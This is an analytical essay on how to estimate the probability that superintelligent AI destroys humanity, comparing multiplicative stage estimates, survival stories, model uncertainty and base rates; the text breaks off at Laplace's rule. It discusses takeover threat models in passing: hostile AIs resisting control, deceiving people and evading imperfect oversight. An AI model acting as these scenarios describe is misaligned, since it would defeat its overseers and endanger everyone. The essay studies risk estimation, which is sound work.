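Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even at 2.6%, a misaligned superintelligence is more likely to kill you than a car accident is, and he wants the world to do much more to prevent this. But he considers Yudkowsky and Soares far too confident.

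Neither AI estimate is directly comparable with their conditional claim. Leaving out the first row of Bentham's Bulldog's table raises his estimate to 2.9%. Leaving out Carlsmith's first two premises raises his to 9.9%, although the AI he describes need not be superintelligent and the catastrophe need not kill everyone. Both estimates are still far below 99%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this way of reasoning tends to produce probabilities that are much too low. He named it the *multiple-stage fallacy* about ten years ago, and *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes his account of the three errors behind it.

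One error is failing to update far enough on the earlier stages. The chain rule uses the chance of the sixth stage in a world where the first five have already happened, and that world may be very different from the one we expected. For example, suppose that in August 2015 we were 90% sure that Trump was a passing fad with a 45% chance of surviving each stage, and 10% sure that he was a strong candidate with a 95% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage is then 50%, as Silver said. But each stage he survives makes it more likely that he is a strong candidate, so his chances at the six stages are 50%, 55%, 62%, 71%, 79% and 86%. They multiply to 8.1%, about five times the answer we get by using 50% throughout.

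Early success can also make later success more likely. According to Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, once Trump had lasted until January 2016, the Republican nomination rules gave him an advantage in the contest, and by early February his victory was nearly inevitable.

Another error is to treat a stage as necessary when there are ways around it. If a friend driving you to the airport has planned a route with 20 turns and has a 90% chance of making each one, the chance of following the whole route is only 12%, but the chance of arriving is far higher.

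The third error comes from people's reluctance to give probabilities near 0 or 1. Getting to work might require ten things to go right, such as the alarm ringing, the car starting and the road being open. If each has a 99% chance, you will get there about 90% of the time. If you refuse to put any of them above 90%, your answer will be about 35%, and splitting the journey into more steps under the same limit would lower it further.

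The alignment researcher accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. The accusation about updating seems the most serious. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, then making AI safe is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog thought, and he should expect less of better methods too. He might also expect less of a ban, since developers who missed the problem once could miss its warning signs. Lowering his 70% for better methods and his 60% for a ban to 40% each raises the total from 2.6% to 7.8%.

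The researcher also lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. People might misuse an AI that does what they tell it. One hostile AI might threaten everyone with a weapon even if nearly all the others are safe. People might gradually hand over control because they can't compete otherwise. Bentham's Bulldog does give misuse a separate probability of 8%, which would bring his total to about 10%.

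He anticipated the objection, and replies that he estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed, and that it would still be far from guaranteed that everyone dies. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake, the *conjunction fallacy*, when they find a detailed story convincing and forget that every detail has to be true.

The chain rule is a theorem, so if the inputs are right, the answer is right, however many stages there are. Somebody who thinks 2.6% is too low therefore has to say which number is wrong or which route is missing, as the researcher goes on to do. Calling an argument a "multiple-stage fallacy" shows where to look for a mistake but doesn't prove that there is one. A high final probability also requires a high probability at every stage. To be 99% sure of disaster once somebody has built a superintelligence, you would have to replace the last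 four of Bentham's Bulldog's survival chances with numbers averaging about 0.25%.

### The same error in reverse

A disjunctive argument can instead make the estimated probability too high. Imagine ten independent ways for an AI to destroy humanity, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance that at least one happens is 9.6%. A cautious person might feel that 1% is too dismissive for something so terrible and give each 10%, which raises the combined probability to 65%.

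The numbers here are the same as in the journey to work. Humanity survives if it avoids all ten disasters, just as you reach work if all ten things go right. In both examples, someone gives each of the ten a 90% chance of going well when the true chance is 99%, so they estimate a 35% chance that everything goes well instead of 90%. This makes the commuter too pessimistic about arriving and the forecaster too pessimistic about survival.

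You can write almost any forecast as a list of steps that must all happen or as a list of routes, any one of which is enough. For example, you can say that disaster requires every safeguard to fail, or that survival requires every threat to fail. People who expect one of these outcomes tend to describe the other as a long list of requirements. To judge who is right, we need good probability estimates for the items and we need to know how far the items depend on one another, because we can't tell from the number of items on either list.

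### How a list changes the estimate

Psychologists have shown that people's probability estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided up for them. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a *fault tree*, a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, and asked them to estimate what share of failures belonged to each branch. The branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, mischief such as vandalism, and all other problems.

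Other participants saw a tree with three of the branches missing. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should have risen by the amount the first group had given the missing three, but it rose much less.

| Tree | "All other problems" | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.8% | |
| Without starting system, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
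| Without battery, fuel system and other engine trouble | 22.7% | 61.1% |

People mostly forgot about whatever the diagram left out. Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did little better. On a shortened tree, they put about 22% of failures under "all other problems", but when the same causes had their own branches, they put about 44% there. They obviously knew that ignition systems fail, but they gave this too little weight when it wasn't on the tree.

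Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results in 1994, which they called *support theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description A has a certain amount of support, s(A), from whatever evidence comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If somebody splits A into two separate parts, A₁ and A₂, then

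s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Mentioning the parts of an event brings more evidence to mind, so the parts together tend to seem more likely than the whole, even though they are the same event.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. Their average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but the average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. Likewise, the students gave unnatural causes 32% on average, but their estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

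The true figures were about 92% for natural causes and 8% for unnatural ones. Splitting the category therefore made the estimate more accurate for natural causes and less accurate for unnatural ones. A more detailed list makes an outcome seem likelier whether or not it is, so adding detail doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

Bentham's Bulldog's stages may be an example of this. He splits success at alignment into two parts, ordinary training and better methods, and gives each a 70% chance. Together they come to 70% plus 70% of the remaining 30%, or 91%. He might have given a lower number if asked directly how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe. If he had said 75%, his total would be 7.2% instead of 2.6%. But 91% may be the better estimate, because thinking about the two parts could have reminded him of real reasons for hope.

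A forecaster can check an estimate by making it in several ways, such as merging some stages, splitting others, or listing the ways to survive and then the ways to die. If the answer changes a lot, it depends at least partly on how the forecaster drew up the list.

### Survival stories

Most estimates of AI risk begin with what has to happen for AI to destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with what has to happen for humanity to survive. They describe four possibilities:

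- In a *technical plateau*, scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI.
- In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research.
- With *alignment*, extremely powerful AI exists but has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- With *oversight*, some AIs do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, stopping at the first heads. We survive if any coin lands heads and are destroyed if all four land tails. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of the four stories' probabilities of failure, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. They count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or people lose the ability to direct their own lives.

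They think all four stories face serious difficulties. Companies are putting a lot of money and talent into AI, and its abilities have grown quickly. A ban would need worldwide agreement, though every country would like the benefits of continuing. AI systems may compete with us for resources and resist our attempts to control them. Oversight would have to be almost perfect for a very long time.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne then calculate the risk for several imaginary people. The last column below leaves out both plateaus, so it is easier to compare with Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional claim.

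| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction | Risk if powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

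The pessimist's chance of survival on each story is a ninth of the strong optimist's, but the pessimist's risk of destruction is 6,561 times as high. Small disagreements about each story can therefore become huge disagreements about the total risk.

Cappelen and his colleagues argue that it is hard to arrive at a very low risk without being extremely confident about something. For example, if you give the two plateaus a combined chance of 50% and want the risk to be under 5%, you have to be at least 90% sure that alignment or oversight will work. That is a fair challenge to optimists, but the table is just as much a challenge to people who are nearly certain of disaster. The pessimist, who gives alignment and oversight only a 10% chance each, arrives at a risk of 81%, and would have to cut both chances to about 0.5% to reach 99%.

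Bentham's Bulldog's five stages are also survival stories. He multiplies their chances of failing in the same way, but his estimate of the risk is much lower because he is more hopeful about alignment. The method can give a high or low estimate, depending on the probabilities used.

In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving. Many superhuman AIs might exist at once, some of them hostile and beyond anyone's control, but the others might stop any one of them from taking over. Humans would then survive even though nobody was overseeing the AIs in the usual sense. If we leave out such possibilities, our estimate of the risk will be too high.

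Dung says that adding a fifth story, "we survive in some other way", wouldn't fix this, because nobody can estimate the chance of a category without some idea of what is in it. The fault-tree experiment suggests he is right to worry, since people gave far too low a probability to "all other problems", which was a category of this kind.

He recommends using both methods. Adding up the chances of the ways AI could destroy us gives a lower bound on the risk, because we will have missed some ways. Multiplying the chances that the survival stories fail gives an upper bound, because we will have missed some of those too. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong. For example, nobody can consistently accept both Carlsmith's 5% and the strong optimist's 0.01%. Carlsmith's figure covers only one kind of catastrophe before 2070, while the strong optimist's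 is supposed to cover thousands of years.

But these are bounds only if their inputs are right. Someone who is too hopeful about alignment will get an "upper bound" that is below the true risk. The same thing happens if a survival story doesn't guarantee survival. You might give alignment 70% because you expect most AIs to have good goals, and forget that one bad AI, or one person misusing a good one, could still destroy everybody.

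In their response, Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's point in principle and are happy to add a story with many AIs, but they doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for not coming, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be strange if your friend stayed away for a reason not on the list.

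That comparison seems too generous. People have been to many parties and know why guests don't come. Mechanics know at least as much about cars, and they still gave missing causes about half the weight they should have. Nobody has seen humanity survive the arrival of superintelligence, so a list of the ways it could happen is probably less complete than a list of reasons guests miss a party or causes of car trouble.

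But missing stories matter less for moderate estimates than for extreme ones. If they would save us 20% of the time when the other four have failed, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25% to 5% and the pessimist's from 66% to 52%, so neither would need to change their mind much. Somebody who was 99% sure of disaster would have to come down to 79%, or to 94% if the missing stories had only a 5% chance of saving us.

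### Risks that build up

A small risk that people face repeatedly can become a near-certainty. If the chance of disaster is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance of disaster is 63%. Over 500 years it is more than 99%. A person who believed this could be almost sure that disaster would eventually happen without knowing when or how, and could still give any particular decade about a 90% chance of passing safely.

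Cappelen and his colleagues rely on this when they argue that oversight is unlikely to ensure our survival over a few thousand years. Over 5,000 years, a yearly risk of one in a thousand adds up to a 99.3% chance of disaster. To keep the total to 10%, the yearly risk would have to average about one in 47,000. They doubt that any safeguard could be that reliable, because most safeguards depend on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch.

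The obvious reply is that the yearly risk might fall. People may get better at safety, and safe AI systems may help them. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years, the total chance of disaster is only about 25%, even if humanity lasts forever. Treating the risk as if it fell continuously, we can get this from

1 − exp(−h × T / ln 2)

where h is the initial yearly risk, 0.01, and T is the time it takes to halve, 20 years.

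The risk has to fall fast enough, though. Suppose it is 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third, and so on. The risk approaches zero, but so does the chance of surviving N years, which is 99/(99 + N), as N grows.

| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Chance of disaster in 100 years | Chance of disaster in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | more than 99.99% |
| Falls as 1/100, 1/101, 1/102, … | 50% | 91% |
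| Halves every 20 years | 25% | 25% |

Disaster is therefore nearly certain in the long run unless the future risks add up to a finite total. Cappelen and his colleagues suspect they don't. They expect AI's abilities and safety methods to improve unevenly, leaving periods when AI can do something dangerous that nobody yet knows how to control. They also think that if AI becomes safe, developers will take the opportunity to make it more powerful, which could make it dangerous again. These claims sound plausible for the near future, but extending them over thousands of years is a guess. A civilisation that had survived several such periods might also stop taking the risk.

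The alignment researcher who criticised Bentham's Bulldog uses the 63% figure as a warning. If you were asked for humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in 2093, given that it had survived through 2092, 99% would feel like a modest, sensible answer because you know very little about that year. But if you gave that answer for every year of the century, you would conclude that we will probably all die, without having learned anything about AI.

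This is another case of the multiple-stage fallacy, and updating matters here too. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk is 2% and a 50% chance that it is zero. Your risk for the first year is 1%, but your risk for the century is 43%, and it can never exceed 50% over any period. If humanity survived the whole century, you should take that as evidence against the danger. The chance that it was real would fall to about 12%, and your risk for the following year would be about a quarter of one percent, not 1%.

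## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability doesn't include the chance that the argument or model behind it is mistaken, which is called *model uncertainty*. If an engineer calculates that a machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding, we can rely on that figure only if the engineer reasoned correctly. We can often ignore model uncertainty for moderate probabilities, but for very high or very low ones it can matter more than anything in the calculation.

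Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it. Let X be the outcome and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The engineer can supply only P(X | A). The rest of us have to estimate P(not A), the chance that the argument is unsound, and P(X | not A), the probability we would give the outcome if the argument is unsound. We can call P(X | not A) the *fallback credence*.

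Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but we think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

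Ord and colleagues call an imperfect argument sound if it predicts the feature we care about accurately enough. Newton's mechanics does this for many purposes, even though physicists have replaced it.

### How often careful people get it wrong

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, because each can fail separately. Lord Kelvin had the wrong theory when he estimated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. He worked from the rate at which the planet loses heat, and nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which supplies more heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory but a bad model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999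 through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

The rate of such errors is harder to estimate. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about one paper in 16,000, but judging by a statistical model, the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Papers can also have serious flaws that nobody notices. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill a patient. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

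Many of those errors wouldn't change a paper's conclusion, and none of the figures comes from arguments about the distant future. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that any long argument has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. The chance is surely higher for an argument about superintelligence, because nobody can test its theory on a superintelligence.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

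Ord and colleagues tested their idea on the safety of particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert everything it touched into more strange matter.

Physicists usually answered that particles from space have been causing more violent collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon and stars are still there. One group used this reasoning to put the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. The true risk would then be higher than two in a billion per year unless the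 fallback credence were below about one in 1.5 million.

The argument turned out to have a gap. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. They repaired the argument and got an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year. But by then the collider had been running for five years without anyone noticing the gap.

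Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would not be dangerous. Several physical theories imply that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and damaged it long ago. If it also lost its charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because each argument covers some of the cases in which the earlier ones fail.

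Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could reasonably have so little doubt about an argument that combines several theories of physics.

Ord and colleagues then worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If we would accept the equivalent of 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the fallback credence must then be below 0.15%. They thought going that low without a further argument would be overly bold, and wanted more analysis before anyone relied on the safety report.

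A physicist might fairly reply that a flaw in a proof of safety isn't evidence of danger. Without the proof, we would still have no good reason to think the collider could make a dangerous black hole, so 0.15% may be too high. The collider has since run for years without incident, but this doesn't settle the matter, since survival was very likely by either side's estimate. Ord and colleagues were right that somebody has to defend the fallback credence, because the answer depends on it.

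### What happens to 99.9%

The same correction lowers very high probabilities. Suppose an argument implies a 99.9% chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone. We think there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, and we would put the risk at 20% if it were. The overall probability is

0.999 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.919

or about 92%. Making the argument more extreme hardly helps. If it implied 99.9999% instead, the total would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

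| Chance that the argument is unsound | Fallback credence 20% | Fallback credence 50% | Fallback credence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 95.9% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 91.9% | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| 30% | 75.9% | 84.9% | 93.9% |

The total falls short of 99.9% by the chance of unsoundness multiplied by the gap between 99.9% and the fallback credence. Lowering the fallback from 80% to 20% makes the shortfall about four times as large, while raising the chance of unsoundness from 1% to 30% makes it 30 times as large, so we should usually worry about the chance of unsoundness first. To stay at 99% overall, we can give the argument at most a 1.1% chance of being unsound if the fallback is 20%, or 4.5% if it is 80%.

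A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. But if there is a 5% chance of a mistake that would ruin both, the chance that both fail is a little over 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares support their forecast with many analogies, including evolution, but several of them depend on the same view of how training shapes an AI's goals, so those would all fail if that view is wrong.

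### Why errors don't cancel out

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) distinguishes the confidence a model gives, assuming the model is right, from the confidence we should have once we allow for its being wrong. It explains why we should adjust a probability for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed, though someone might object that a flawed argument is as likely to give too low a probability as too high a one.

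Alexander imagines that a forecasting site's computer model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. The chance that the programmer made a mistake or that someone swapped the candidates' names is far greater than one in a billion. If either happened, we know little more than we did before anybody ran the model, when we might have said 50%. The possibility of error therefore pulls our estimate back towards 50%. He adds that if a man reported hallucinating an angel who gave the same odds, we wouldn't accept them just because the angel could have been too cautious as easily as too confident.

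Our trust in an argument limits how much it can change our estimate of a probability. If we are 99% sure that an argument is sound, Alexander says, it can reduce our estimate by a factor of only about a hundred. Alexander applies this to online discussions of the Large Hadron Collider, in which one person put the chance of disaster at one in 10²⁵ because cosmic rays cause so many collisions without disaster. The simple version of that argument had a flaw, since a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might stay.

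Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist who calculated that the odds against a living cell assembling by chance were 10^4,478,296 to one, and concluded that God had almost certainly made it. Alexander thinks the arithmetic was probably right. But the calculation assumed that all the parts came together at random, and biologists don't think life began that way. The odds didn't account for the chance that this assumption was wrong.

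### How many such claims could you make?

Yudkowsky's *Infinite Certainty* (2008) offers a way to test whether a high credence is reasonable. If you are 99.99% sure of something, you are claiming you could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. At 99.9999%, you would have to make a million such statements and be wrong about once, which would take about a year at one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day.

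Yudkowsky thinks you might reach 99.99% for "2 + 2 = 4" but not for "53 is a prime number". This seems too strict. If 53 were the product of two smaller whole numbers, one of them would be below 8, so you need only check that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it. Many people have done this and agreed. But Yudkowsky asks you to imagine using a new method for each of your 10,000 statements, and he is surely right that you would then make more than one mistake.

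The disagreement is about which statements count as similar. A confidence of 99.99% is easy to defend if we compare 53 with other small numbers that thousands of people have checked, but not if we compare it with everything a person might feel equally sure about. People who say they are 99% sure are wrong more than 1% of the time, as *Infinite Certainty* itself warns.

We can apply Yudkowsky's test to his own forecast. The 99.5% he gave the New York Times reporter allows one mistake in 200. The obvious comparison is with 200 new arguments about how unprecedented technologies will turn out, none of which can be checked before the event. It is hard to believe that anyone could get 199 right. Yudkowsky would probably prefer to compare his forecast with predictions that rocks will fall or that a much stronger chess player will win. But we can make that comparison only if we already accept his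 argument that his forecast resembles those predictions.

### Lottery tickets and dropped pencils

We can be nearly certain of some outcomes without claiming to be infallible. For example, a ticket in the six-from-49 lottery has about one chance in 14 million of winning the jackpot, so we can be confident, with a probability above 0.9999999, that it will not win it.

The prediction that the ticket will lose passes Yudkowsky's test easily. We could write down, for each possible combination, that it will lose the next draw, and exactly one of those almost 14 million statements would be wrong.

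Alexander gives another reason. Even if we have misunderstood how a lottery works, we have no reason to think our mistake favours a particular ticket. If somebody rigged the draw, they probably did it for somebody else's ticket. In the formula, the fallback credence that the ticket loses is almost the same as the original one, so it hardly matters how likely the argument is to be unsound. This changes if we learn something about the buyer. If the buyer is married to the official who runs the draw, and we think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they fixed it together, the ticket's chance of winning rises from one in 14 million to about one in a thousand.

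Alexander also considers a lottery commissioner who decides everyone is a winner and splits the jackpot among them. In a lottery with a billion players, he thinks this is more likely than any particular player winning in the normal way. So even with a lottery, we have to be careful about what counts as the outcome.

An argument about superintelligence differs from the lottery in both respects. Lottery organisers have held thousands of draws, and anyone who found a bias could profit from it, so people have had plenty of chances to find a mistake in the theory. Nobody has tested the argument about superintelligence in this way. And if it failed, we would have no symmetry to keep our credence near 1.

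Our fallback credence is the one we should hold if the counting argument is unsound, so we can't use that argument to choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that the fallback credence should be very high too, because so few of an AI's possible goals would let people survive, but that is the counting argument. Other reasons, such as the general danger of creating something more capable than ourselves, might justify 50% or even 80%, but they don't seem strong enough to justify 99%.

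Ord and colleagues consider a more practical version of the objection, which is that their method might seem to forbid dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that because there is no plausible way for a pencil to cause such a disaster, *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. This reply wouldn't work for a machine with a plausible way of causing harm.

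They also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take a report's one-in-a-billion figure at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. Our estimate should still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### People who are sure AI is safe

Confident optimists have to make the same correction. Suppose someone has an argument that the risk from superintelligence is only 0.1%. If we use the same numbers as before, a 10% chance that the argument is unsound and a fallback credence of 20%, the risk is

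0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0209

or about 2.1%, roughly 21 times what the argument implied. Replacing 0.1% with one in a billion would only bring the total down to 2%. Anyone who wants to claim a risk of one in a million has to be almost perfectly sure of their argument, or to have an extremely low fallback credence that they can defend separately.

Whether the optimist or the pessimist has the harder task depends on the fallback credence, the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong. Suppose it is 20%. An optimist whose argument puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% can allow a 4.5% chance that the argument is wrong and still be 99% sure of safety. A pessimist whose argument puts it at 99.9% can allow only a 1.1% chance of error and still be 99% sure of disaster. If the fallback is 80%, the 4.5% and 1.1% swap. The two sides needn't use the same fallback, because the failure of an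 argument for safety may be different evidence about the outcome than the failure of an argument for disaster.

The correction also matters more for what optimists should do. A pessimist whose estimate of the risk falls from 99.9% to 92% will probably still want to stop the development of superintelligence. But if an optimist's estimate rises from one in a billion to 2%, a risk nobody would bother with has become one that most people would refuse to take with their own lives.

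### Possibilities nobody has thought of

An argument can also fail because nobody has thought of the right possibility. Philosophers of science handle this by adding a *catch-all hypothesis* to their list of theories, which says that all the others are false. They usually credit the idea to the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony, who discussed it in a 1970 essay on scientific inference. With a catch-all, the probabilities can add up to 1 even when the right theory is missing from the list.

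It is hard to decide how much probability to give the possibility that the argument is wrong. *The "catch-all" factor* (2015) reprints an exchange between two statisticians, G. A. Barnard and L. J. Savage. Barnard objected that nobody can ever list every hypothesis. Savage replied that you can complete the list by adding "something else", which works well if you honestly believe it is rather improbable. It isn't clear that anybody can honestly believe that when the question is about superintelligence.

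The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks scientists often can't think of every serious alternative to a theory. In a 2006 book, he describes episodes in which scientists became confident of a theory by ruling out all the rivals they knew of. Later scientists preferred a theory the earlier ones had never considered. He infers that today's fundamental theories probably also have *unconceived alternatives* that fit the evidence at least as well.

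Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, shows how much this limits arguments by elimination. Suppose you give your best theory 30%, its known rivals 40% altogether, and the catch-all 30%. If experiments rule out every known rival, the best theory's probability rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5

You can't raise your confidence any further by ruling out known rivals, because none are left. To reach 99%, you would have had to give the catch-all a probability of only about 0.3% at the start. Direct evidence against the catch-all is also hard to find, because you can't derive testable predictions from a theory that nobody has stated.

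Ruhmkorff doesn't think Stanford has proved his case. Stanford's history shows that people are bad at noticing good alternatives when they exist, but it doesn't follow that any exist now. Scientists might gain evidence that they have found all the good alternatives, for example if a theory lasts for a very long time while well-funded critics try hard to replace it. The theory behind the ice cube's melting has come much closer to having that kind of evidence than any theory of what a superintelligence would want.

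Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, points out that scientists can also fail to think of models, methods and experiments. This matters for AI because people often predict disaster by showing that each proposed method of making superintelligence safe would fail. Suppose you start with a 30% probability of disaster, a 60% probability that a known method prevents it, and a 10% probability that an unknown method does. If you then find that every known method would fail, and learn nothing about the unknown ones, your probability of disaster rises only to 75%.

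If many clever people have looked for a solution for years and found only bad ones, it becomes less likely that a good one exists. How much less likely depends on how hard they have looked and whether they could have recognised a solution before anyone built the systems it was for.

### Which way do the unknowns lean?

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) study how to reason when you suspect that you have missed something, a condition they call *limited awareness*. You may have missed a possibility because nobody has the concepts for it, or because you have forgotten it. They think you can't sensibly consider everything you have missed, but you can consider a vaguer category, such as "some side effect we haven't foreseen", and estimate how likely and how bad it would be.

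Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to go ahead in every situation she can describe, yet still decide against it because of possibilities she can't describe. They say she can base this judgement on experience. They think people should expect surprises when doing something new or complicated. She might reasonably expect bad ones, they think, because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often disrupted nature and society. Early industrialists, for example, had no idea they might change the climate.

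This is one reason to think that unknown possibilities favour disaster. A stronger reason is that a superintelligence that wanted us dead would be better than we are at discovering new weapons and new ways to deceive people, so most of the unknown options in a conflict would help the AI. Similarly, a strong chess player benefits from a complicated position that neither side has studied.

But that reason applies only after somebody has built a hostile superintelligence. Before then, the unknown possibilities include better training methods and ways of seeing an AI's goals, and people are looking for those. Surprises can also be good. Steele and Stefánsson mention that Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when importing coal seemed a reasonable alternative. The people who chose hydropower didn't know it would also do less harm to the climate. New technologies have had many bad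 side effects, but none has killed everyone, so their record supports a forecast of trouble much better than a forecast of extinction.

We could instead say that we know nothing about the unknown possibilities, so they favour neither side. This could mean that half of them lead to disaster, or that they lead to disaster as often as the known ones do. Someone who is 99% sure of disaster on the known paths must assume the second to stay at 99% overall, which is a strong claim about possibilities they can't describe.

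Thinking of a new possibility can also change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you wonder whether your partner and your friend are having an affair or are just close friends. Then it occurs to you that they might be organising a surprise party. If they are, an affair becomes less likely compared with a close friendship. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for how to revise your beliefs when you think of a new possibility.

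They do set out an argument for a rule you can use beforehand, which is that your credence now should match the average credence you expect to have later. Suppose you are 99% sure of disaster. You think there is a 90% chance that you will still be 99% sure after a few more years of learning about AI, and a 10% chance that you will discover something that lowers your credence to 50%. The average is 94.1%, so by this rule you shouldn't be at 99% today. You could stay at 99% only if you also expected some discoveries to make you surer, and these could raise your credence by one point at most.

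For someone who is nearly certain, then, it matters less which side the unknown possibilities favour. Suppose disaster has a 99% probability on the known paths, and unknown paths have a combined probability of 10%.

| Share of unknown paths that end in disaster | Overall probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 91.1% |

Even if the chance of disaster on the unknown paths is 90%, including them lowers the forecast. For an optimist who gives disaster a 1% chance on the known paths, including the unknown ones raises it. Even if the chance of disaster on those is only 10%, the overall risk nearly doubles, to 1.9%.

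## Events that have never happened: base rates and their limits

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The *base rate* of an event is how often it has happened in a group of similar cases, and the *reference class* is the group the forecaster chooses. Forecasters often recommend starting from a base rate and then adjusting it for whatever is unusual about the case. This is hard for superintelligence, because nobody has built one and humanity has never gone extinct. But we can still learn something from a count of zero, and in the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to calculate how much.

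### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose an event has the same unknown chance p of happening in every trial, and one trial doesn't affect the next. Laplace assumed that, before we see any trials, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of n trials without the event is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the probability of n + m trials without the event is 1/(n + m + 1). If n quiet trials have already happened, we divide the second probability by the first to get the chance that the next m will be quiet too, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one event in the next m trials is therefore

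1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

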